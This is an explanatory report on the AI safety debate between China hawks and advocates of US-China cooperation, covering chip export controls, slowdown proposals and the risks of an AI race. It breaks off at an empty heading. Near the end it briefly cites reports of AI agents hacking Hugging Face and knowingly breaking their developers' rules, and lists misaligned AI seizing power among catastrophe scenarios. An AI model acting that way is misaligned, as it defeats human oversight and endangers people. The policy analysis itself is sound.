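# China Hawks and Cooperation Advocates in AI Safety

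## What the two camps agree on and where they part

Many people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) fear that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, but they disagree about China. One group, usually called China hawks, though many of them reject the name, holds that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China for the technology to arrive safely. The other group, the cooperation advocates, holds that a race between the two countries is itself a central danger, and favours talks, agreed limits or a joint halt.

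The two camps disagree over two decisions in Washington. One is whether to sell China the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI. The United States tightened its restrictions on those chips, and on the equipment for making them, in October 2022, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). President Trump has since loosened the restrictions on the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review applications to export it case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened controls by requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese firms had been using data centres abroad, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

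The other decision is whether to offer Beijing a mutual slowdown, in which both countries would hold back their strongest systems. No such slowdown is under way, though the summit of September 2026 produced a dialogue on AI risks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling powerful chips to China but supports an AI slowdown, whereas one might expect hawks to oppose both and cooperation advocates to support both. In a September 2026 essay quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. The final step of the essay's plan is an attempt at coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

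### The premises they share

Both camps expect AI to become extremely powerful, perhaps within a few years. Two terms mark the stages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which has muddied the word in 2026.)

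Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three families, two of which explain most of the quarrel over China. The "dominance doctrine" holds that AI systems will at some point do most AI research. Human researchers would then no longer limit the speed of progress, so whoever is ahead would improve faster than whoever is behind, and a small gap would grow until nobody could close it. The leader would turn this advantage into new weapons and defences and could disarm its rivals at little cost. The "extinction doctrine" accepts roughly the same forecast of speed and power but denies that anyone will be able to control the result. On this view, AI systems will probably act against human intentions, and people will no longer be able to correct or stop them.

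People in the third family, the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation. They play little part in the dispute among those who fear catastrophe, but they matter later in this report because many who want America to beat China reason this way.

Loss of control is only one of the feared catastrophes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also lists misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI head Sam Altman names both loss of control and the concentration of too much power in one person or company. Hawks also fear the concentration of power in one government. People from both camps, including Amodei and Altman, signed the same 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

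The two camps differ in how much weight they give to control. The nationality of a superintelligence's builders matters enormously if they can direct it and makes little difference if they cannot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) summarizes the cooperation advocates' view as three risks to the United States: losing a race, provoking a war that might turn nuclear, and losing control to AI itself.

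It would be too neat, though, to give the first fear to one camp and the second to the other. Amadori and colleagues themselves note that many experts hedge across the doctrines, and safety-concerned hawks are a clear case. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, in February 2025, Amodei said that worry about racing and support for chip controls "aren't really opposed". The race that troubled him was one between equals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from his company, spells out the mechanism. When two sides run neck and neck, companies feel pressure to release models before they have tested them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead relieves that pressure. (A lead, in this debate, is the time by which one country's best models are ahead of the other's, usually given in months.)

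Both camps agree that close competition erodes safety. Hawks would address this by building a large lead over China, while cooperation advocates would end the race.

### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves three questions that a person can answer separately, but discussion inside the field often treats it as a single line with two ends. A typical Effective Altruism Forum post, *Are you here to win or the win the race?*, contrasts people who want to slow down, regulate the laboratories and try international cooperation with people who want safe AI but also want the United States to beat China, because they think an American lead would give more time for safety. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, draws a similar line between those who would race to it safely and those who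 would not race. These divisions reflect something real about people's loyalties, but they are a poor guide to policy because they merge the three questions.

Views on how fast the United States should develop AI range from full speed, through a deliberate slowing that lets safety work keep up (now often called pacing), to a halt. Some advocates of a halt would never build superintelligence, while others would wait until someone can show that it is safe. Several people who replied to Tegmark thought this difference has no practical consequence yet, since both groups want the same moratorium first.

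One question is whether to deny China chips through export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. These controls target compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run models. Compute appeals to policymakers as a target because it is physical, whereas talent, ideas and finished models cross borders easily. This is especially true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

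*Should a government seek binding limits with China?* A government can hold talks, exchange safety research or set up a hotline without accepting any limit on what it builds. Under a binding limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs, each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

The positions that people actually hold combine the answers in several ways.

| Position | Speed of US development | Advanced chips for China | Limits agreed with China |
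|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration, 2026 | Fast, with no slowdown | Withhold the best; license H200s case by case | Talks on AI risks |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Stay ahead, if possible by 12–24 months | Withhold, and close loopholes | Dialogue on safety, from a position of strength |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower, without losing the lead | Withhold | Attempt coordination, with checks on compliance |
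| Brundage and Werner, April 2025 | Keep competing | Controls only buy time | Yes, if each side can verify the other |
| Advocates of a moratorium | Stop short of superintelligence | No single answer follows | Yet to be agreed, but central to the plan |

The position in the fourth row is perhaps the least familiar. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expect China to acquire very powerful AI whatever Washington does, even if it stays behind the United States. They conclude that the United States should keep competing while negotiating a deal with Beijing over the dangers both countries face, as it did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons.

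People can also favour slower AI development while doubting that an international agreement is feasible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both took this position at the World Economic Forum in January 2026.

Containment and cooperation are separate questions, but pursuing one can make the other harder. Three Chinese researchers whom the state-run *Global Times* assembled in September 2026 complained, by Stan's account, that Amodei wants both at once. The objection has force, because a government that is being denied chips has reason to suspect that a proposed slowdown is another attempt to contain it. Anthropic argues that talks go best when the United States has a large advantage, because Beijing then has more reason to listen. Brundage and Werner would instead reassure Chinese leaders that American AI is no threat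 to their rule. Which approach works better depends partly on how bargaining works and partly on China, so neither camp can settle the question by appealing to the risks of AI alone.

### Wanting to win without fearing catastrophe

Most of the politicians and companies that talk about beating China in AI belong to neither camp. They want the United States to win for money, military strength or national standing, with little or no concern about catastrophe. They can look like safety-concerned hawks because both groups talk about staying ahead.

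They disagree most visibly about pace. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump replied that such efforts were part of a conspiracy that could let China overtake the United States. Yet NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* found that both men agree China must not catch up. Trump wants the lead for its own sake, while a safety-concerned hawk wants it partly so that the United States can give up some of it to allow time for testing and for research into how to control the systems.

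Those who want the United States to win the AI race disagree about selling chips to China. *Trump Says the US Will 'Referee' Nvidia's Chip Talks with China* (Alleyne, 2025) reported that Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued that Washington overstated the security risk and that shutting American firms out of China would weaken American leadership. He and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, lobbied for the H200 sales, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). Members of Congress such as John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, favor tighter controls, a position that does not require any opinion about loss of control. Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as a way to close loopholes, in a statement carried by Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*.

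Safety-concerned hawks therefore have different allies on different questions. On chips, they side with security-minded legislators against Nvidia. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, presented access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most important factor within America's control that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. On the pace of AI development, these hawks are closer to the cooperation advocates. The ideas have also mixed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the chip controls, traces them partly to "compute governance", the proposal to govern AI through the chips it runs on.

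Individuals are harder to sort into camps than arguments are. Trump has spoken of AI as "the rabbit that gets away", which Brundage and Werner take as a sign that he knows of the danger of losing control. Anthropic's motives are also open to question. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the three researchers in the *Global Times*, observed that the company competes with Chinese open-source models, so restrictions on China would help its business. Nvidia has a commercial interest on the other side. These interests are a reason to judge the companies' claims by the evidence, but they don't make the claims false.

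Amodei, at least, does not avoid the label "hawk". He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026) noted this with some scorn in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

### Five disputes of fact

Part of the disagreement is about values. Someone who thinks lasting world dominance by the Chinese Communist Party would be nearly as bad as extinction will accept larger risks to prevent it than someone who thinks it would be merely very bad. Evidence will do little to change either view. But much of the disagreement depends on five factual questions on which there is evidence.

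One disagreement is over what China's leaders want. Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counters that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. These claims can both be true, since a government may want to lead the AI industry without racing to build superintelligence. The hawks' case is much stronger if China is in fact racing to build it.

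The size of the American lead is also in dispute. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best US systems were at least several months ahead, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. KPBS reported in September that Chinese models are, by some measures, just as capable. The size of the lead affects how long the United States could slow down and still stay ahead, which would be a long time with a two-year lead but very little with a three-month one.

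The two camps also disagree about how well the chip controls have worked. Anthropic considers them a great success and blames smuggling and other loopholes for the strength of Chinese models. Brundage and Werner accept that the controls have slowed China but think Chinese researchers have also learned to do more with fewer chips as a result. The Korea Times cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 percent of China's own market for AI servers in 2026. That would not necessarily mean the controls have failed, because a large share of a market short of foreign chips can still be a small amount of compute.

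A fourth dispute is over whether talk of a race helps to bring one about. Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing comes to see American AI as a threat to its survival, it may cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or merge its AI companies into a national champion. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. But it regards the contest itself as a fact that both governments acknowledge, in which case gentler language would change little.

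The last question is whether the two governments could reach a deal and verify compliance. Brundage and Werner suggest tracking the use of computing power, and cite a Cold War experiment in which the superpowers tested ways to verify nuclear treaties. Progress has been modest. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, a far smaller undertaking than a cap on training. By mid-November it was still not working, according to people quoted by Head Topics. Two days after that report, the two presidents met in Shenzhen. They promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account relayed in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

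## The case for keeping the United States ahead

Hawks who fear catastrophe have made their case in several versions since 2024. In terms that its holders would accept, the argument runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI will decide the balance of military and economic power between states.
2. An authoritarian government that held the lead could make repression permanent at home, and might extend it abroad.
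3. When the leading countries are close together, laboratories skip precautions for fear of losing, which makes a catastrophe more likely.
4. A country with a long lead can afford to slow down at the dangerous moments, and democracies that had such a lead would do so.

If all four steps hold, a large lead for the United States and its allies protects both freedom and safety. Someone who worries only about Chinese power needs only the first two steps. The safety argument also depends on the claim that democracies would use their lead to be more cautious, and that claim has the least evidence behind it.

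### Aschenbrenner's version

The best-known statement of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He founded an investment firm focused on AGI around the same time, according to his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Mark Brakel (2024), who argues for cooperation with China, conceded in *Panda vs. Eagle* that the essays had taken AI policy circles by storm.

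The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts from military power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the one the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. If technology advances ten times faster than usual, a lead of two or three years would be as large an advantage as the coalition's 20 to 30 years.

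Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, since better sensors might find submarines and swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missile launchers. An edge of this size is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* explains that Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for an advantage that would let its holder dominate the world completely. Aschenbrenner adds that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI systems begin to improve themselves very rapidly.

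Aschenbrenner argues that dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might one day refuse an order or join a revolt. A robotic force that obeyed one leader perfectly would remove that danger, and with it most of the ways in which dictatorships have ended. He says he prefers democracy because it lets people find and correct their mistakes, not because its values are better, since he does not know what the right values are.

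He also expected China to be a serious competitor once its leaders took AGI seriously. He thought that it could probably make adequate chips at home within a few years, that the tighter limit on the largest data centres would be electricity, and that China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States. Its laboratories lagged in algorithms, but American companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal what it lacked. This is an awkward inheritance for later hawks, who treat chips as the thing that holds China back. It also attaches a condition to the whole argument, because a lead that a rival can copy onto a disk is not one that anybody can spend. (Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028, partly for this reason.)

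On safety, he thinks that with a two-month lead, the United States would rush through the most dangerous period without any margin for error. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of the acceleration or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

He dismisses a safety treaty as fanciful. He argues that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that a lead of a few months could decide who dominates, so each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. He thinks the nuclear agreements of the 1980s were more stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win.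 Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and Beijing would accept common safety rules and limits on proliferation.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed a more diplomatic plan called "entente". A coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Tegmark said that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses the same name, and that the strategy was gaining support among people in national security, AI safety and technology.

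Amodei explains the fear behind the plan most clearly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He agrees with the dominance doctrine that a lead will grow once AI builds its own successors, and he wants to be sure no authoritarian country reaches that point first. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state.

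A stable balance of power would not satisfy Amodei, because several blocs might hold each other in check while each used AI to repress its own population. People without powerful AI of their own could not overthrow such a government. He hopes a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit these abuses. This aim goes beyond self-defence, as readers in Beijing would notice.

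Democratic governments come second on his list of threats, ahead of AI companies such as his own. He would let them use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them resemble their adversaries, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens. He is less certain about autonomous weapons. He thinks democracies may need them but fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. These limits matter to the argument because an American lead protects freedom only if the American government does not abuse it.

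In the same essay, he explains how the lead would make AI development safer. He considers it untenable to stop development, or even to slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them comply with an agreement to stop. But he argues that democracies could deny those countries chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, and use the resulting lead to build powerful AI more carefully while still winning comfortably.

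*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives the coalition something like terms of membership. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and withhold them from adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI and renounce AI-powered repression. Countries less naturally aligned with the democracies could join if they met these standards, and ideally every country would. China could in principle apply, but the Party would have to give up methods it now uses to govern, so the offer in effect excludes the present government.

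### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* paper of May 2026 turns the argument into a policy programme. Anthropic sees the competition as taking place on four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries build the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries put AI to use most effectively in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips, data centres and models the world economy runs on.
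- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval.

It considers intelligence the most important, because better models also help to win customers at home and abroad.

In the scenario Anthropic wants, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and curbs distillation, in which a laboratory trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. When American laboratories make a leap that year, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs most of the world economy, while Chinese companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies and skilled researchers, who help extend it, and gives the United States more leverage when it seeks China's cooperation.

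In the other scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. The Chinese state deploys them in the economy and the armed forces faster than Americans adopt theirs, so China gains ground even though its systems are slightly weaker. Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer countries, giving Beijing influence there. Chinese military hackers also get further into American infrastructure.

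Like Aschenbrenner in his plan for a deal, Anthropic prefers to hold safety talks from a large advantage, since a rival that cannot win has more reason to settle. Anthropic gives no historical example of this. Aschenbrenner cites the treaty under which America shared peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for an international ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted that treaty together, when neither could disarm the other. The treaty shows that a strong country can make bargains with much weaker ones, but it is little evidence of how a chief rival that has fallen behind would bargain.

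Using chip controls to keep the lead may also make the talks harder. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that tighter controls will undermine cooperation on safety, especially if governments one day want to use features built into chips to check that others are keeping an agreement. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback.

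### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

Neither of Anthropic's scenarios covers a United States that is far ahead of China and still reckless. In the favourable scenario, the American lead is growing in 2028, whereas a country that used its lead to proceed more cautiously would expect the lead to shrink, or at least grow more slowly. Anthropic recommends closing the chip loopholes, stopping distillation and promoting American AI abroad, but none of these policies concerns what American laboratories should do with the time they gain.

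A long national lead removes only one source of pressure on American laboratories, because they also compete with each other. If OpenAI delays a model for six months of safety work, it may lose customers to Anthropic or Google even if China is two years behind. Amodei acknowledges the problem and says that a common legal framework would have to manage the race among companies in democracies. But he reports in the same essay that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest rules Anthropic proposed.

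Amodei's explanation for their refusal creates a further difficulty. Hawks say that laboratories hurry because they fear being overtaken, and if that is right, a lead should make them hurry less. But Amodei says restraint is very hard for any society because AI could generate trillions of dollars a year, and a lead over China does not reduce that incentive. Aschenbrenner's case against treaties has the same weakness. He thinks a government that had signed an agreement would be too tempted to seize a decisive advantage, so he needs some reason to expect a government with a two-year lead and no agreement to resist that temptation.

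There is a little evidence from experience on whether a lead produces caution. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between American and Chinese models, once estimated at 12 to 14 months, has narrowed to two or three. If the earlier estimate was right, the United States has already had a lead within the lower end of the range Anthropic hopes for, and did not use it to slow down. A hawk can fairly answer that models were much less dangerous then, so there was less reason to pause. Even so, the episode does not support the idea that a lead is enough to produce caution.

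The hawks' best reply is that a lead is necessary for safety even if it is not sufficient. A government that is level with its rival cannot pause without falling behind, but one that is two years ahead has that option. Amodei has also tried to set out what else safety requires. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that independent evaluators test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. By September 2026 Amodei was asking for a deliberate slowdown within the limits of the American lead.

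This reply is good, but it changes what the argument supports. On this account, chip controls make AI safer when the country that benefits from them also restrains its own laboratories. A government that adopts the controls but refuses the restraint gains a lead without making AI safer, and that was roughly American policy in late 2026. Hawks then have to judge whether a lead held by such a government is still better than a close race. Many would say it is, because a later government might use the time better. That is a reasonable bet, but a much weaker claim than that a lead makes AI safer.

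Ding doubts even the premise that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that when teams keep their progress private, adding teams increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at higher levels. This only weakly supports his doubt, because the finding concerns the number of competitors and doesn't directly address the size of the leader's advantage. But he is right that researchers have studied the question less than its importance deserves.

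### Whether a lead in models becomes lasting power

The argument also assumes that better models give a country power over other states. Amodei says a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects that this skips several steps. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a country leads in when it "leads in AI", since one country might have the best mathematical reasoner while another has more AI at work in its factories, vehicles and hospitals.

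Bauschard judges an advantage by the specific things it lets one side do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could break into American weapons systems and the Americans could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, but a higher score on a general test would not give it that advantage. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and military units that know how to use them, none of which a better model directly supplies.

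Ding makes a similar point from history. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are used throughout an economy, and found that all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it affected communication, transport and logistics more than weapons. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". If the true figure is a decade or more, the years up to 2028 lose much of their special importance. The drawbacks of chip controls, such as encouraging China to build its own chip industry, would also have time to offset the benefits.

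China's slow diffusion of technology also undermines the argument that it could win by adopting AI faster. Ding points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong domestic providers. His research also suggests that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. On this evidence, China would still trail the United States in using AI even if its models were just as good.

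Hawks reply that earlier technologies needed people to install them. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, for example, but a sufficiently capable AI could do the redesign itself. Ding considers this possibility briefly, describing an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product. The team of three engineers had to reorganise their work and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up bad output. The example shows that current systems need a lot of human adjustment, but it cannot show that much more capable systems will.

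The answer probably differs between fields. The hawks' timetable is plausible for software, which needs no factory. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Armies, power grids and industries are harder to change quickly. The Gulf War analogy holds only if they also change quickly, because the coalition won with weapons it had already built, fielded and trained its soldiers to use.

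Even a real advantage might not last. An article for the Lowy Institute argues that the United States would lose its lead in superintelligence, as it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb, unless the advantage is decisive immediately. The Asia Society adds that models are becoming interchangeable. In 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month. But that is evidence about today's market, and hawks are talking about a later period in which AI does the research and small leads grow.

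If they are right about that period, a large American lead might provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Aschenbrenner also writes that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", at least at the start, and he offers his deal partly to avert one. The deal would work only if China believed that it had already lost and that the winner would keep its promise to leave China alone.

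## The case against racing

Hawks assume that a country gains by reaching powerful AI first. Katja Grace, who surveys AI experts for the research group AI Impacts, challenged that assumption in "AI Is Not an Arms Race", published in Time in May 2023. In an ordinary arms race, two countries keep buying weapons but neither gains on the other. Both end up poorer, yet neither dares to stop alone because it could then lose a war. Grace thinks AI is different because the winner may be the AI itself, in which case the country that rushes loses along with everyone else. She pictures a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints because he worries that Bob will and thinks he can do it more carefully.

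Grace thought the case for going slowly depended on several facts, such as how much safety a slower pace adds, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger rises when another party speeds up, and how others respond. Much of the later work on the subject has been an attempt to answer these questions.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when the prizes don't reward it, so the fact that governments and companies are racing doesn't show that their incentives favor it. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, although nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is a poor reason to join in. She thinks the distinction between racing and having an incentive to race matters because people use "the race" to justify imposing risks on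 others and giving up on coordination, as if no rival could ever have a reason to stop.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) developed the idea into a full argument. They grant the hawks' main premises: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who that is, and some rival is racing or soon will be. They argue only from national self-interest, so their conclusion does not depend on Americans caring about anyone else.

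By their definition, a country races when its AI policy aims mainly at reaching AGI before others. Such a country avoids anything that would slow its own laboratories and tries to slow its rivals'. The Trump administration's policy in 2026 roughly fits this definition, though the H200 sales do not. Amodei's September 2026 plan fits only partly, because he would withhold chips from China but also slow American development. The case against racing therefore applies much more strongly to the administration's policy than to his plan.

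The two philosophers wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall in October 2026. The paper explains how each of the race's three risks (defeat, war and loss of control) would arise.

### The risk of losing

The United States might lose a race to superintelligence. This is a good argument against racing only if American racing causes China to race too, because the fear of losing is otherwise a reason to run harder. Rendall and colleagues think it might. In their view, China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first (a claim examined in a later section), but it may feel compelled to try if Washington insists that the winner takes everything, and the United States would then have turned a comfortable position into a contest.

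Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a government that sees its rival racing may conclude that it must race to avoid domination, and may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they did not think a true race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models openly. A year later Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and took the H200 sales as a sign that even the US government was not racing consistently.

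A decisive lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat AI progress as a series of levels. Dominance may depend on how many levels separate two countries. A country at level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15 but do little to one at level 29, whereas hawks tend to imagine some level at which a country dominates everyone below it. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, and theft makes it easier still. Observers generally put AI companies at two or three on an influential five-step scale of cybersecurity, where only the top step keeps out a determined and well-resourced state.

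A hawk can answer that self-improving AI would soon open a gap of many levels. The two philosophers reply that people are most likely to lose control of the systems during such an explosion, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. The strength of that reply depends on how likely one thinks loss of control is, and the camps already disagree about that.

### How a race could start a war

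A race would speed up the automation of warfare, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several nations have given assurances that they won't, but a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. An enemy might also trick the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed a worrying tendency to escalate towards nuclear use. Those models are now old, and the two philosophers concede that well-trained AI might make military decisions more reliable.

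AI also makes it harder to know who is stronger. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have only imprecise tests of AI capability. Two countries might therefore each enter a war expecting to win. One might be mistaken because its rival had already secretly broken into its weapons systems.

Another worry is Aschenbrenner's claim that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that believed its missiles were vulnerable would have a reason to fire them early.

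The most direct path is preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that shape this risk. Brakel was confident in 2024 that China and Russia would probably strike first if they expected permanent American dominance. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it makes a large share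 of the world's advanced chips and China and the United States already dispute its status.

Leaders' disbelief that superintelligence is near and decisive makes them careless about AI, but it also makes them less likely to start a war over it. If cooperation advocates persuade Beijing and Washington otherwise, they give both governments a reason to be careful and also a reason to strike.

Experts have not settled when the danger would be greatest. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) debates whether it lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the rapid race itself. Either way, war is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it with tolerable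 losses.

### Why haste makes losing control more likely

Both camps accept that close competition tempts developers to skip precautions. A race also makes it harder for the two countries to share safety research and encourages secrecy, which keeps outsiders from examining the risks. If each party judges for itself whether a system is safe enough, the least cautious one decides for everybody.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would also waste much of today's safety research. They use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which each developer has a "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the level it has reached. Much of today's safety research consists of testing systems to learn when the frontier is about to pass the safety range. The resulting warnings are useful only if the developer can then stop, which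 a racing developer can't do.

Hawks reply that researchers learn most from studying powerful systems, and that those systems may eventually do safety research themselves, so slower AI could mean slower safety work. The two philosophers accept part of this, but they note that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability before more dangerous ones arrive. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the extra time researchers would turn into real progress.

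Even perfect alignment would leave other dangers. The same paper lists five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- Misaligned AI seizes power.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A state starts a preventive war.
- A series of smaller disruptions ends in collapse.
- People gradually hand over decisions until they no longer control their own institutions.

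Alignment research directly addresses only misaligned AI. The rest call for laws, agreements and new habits, which faster computers do little to hurry along.

The likelihood of losing control of AI is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break their developers' rules, citing reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But AI could seek power without managing to take over, and Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review that found it hard to be very confident either way.

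### Dialogue, slowdown or ban

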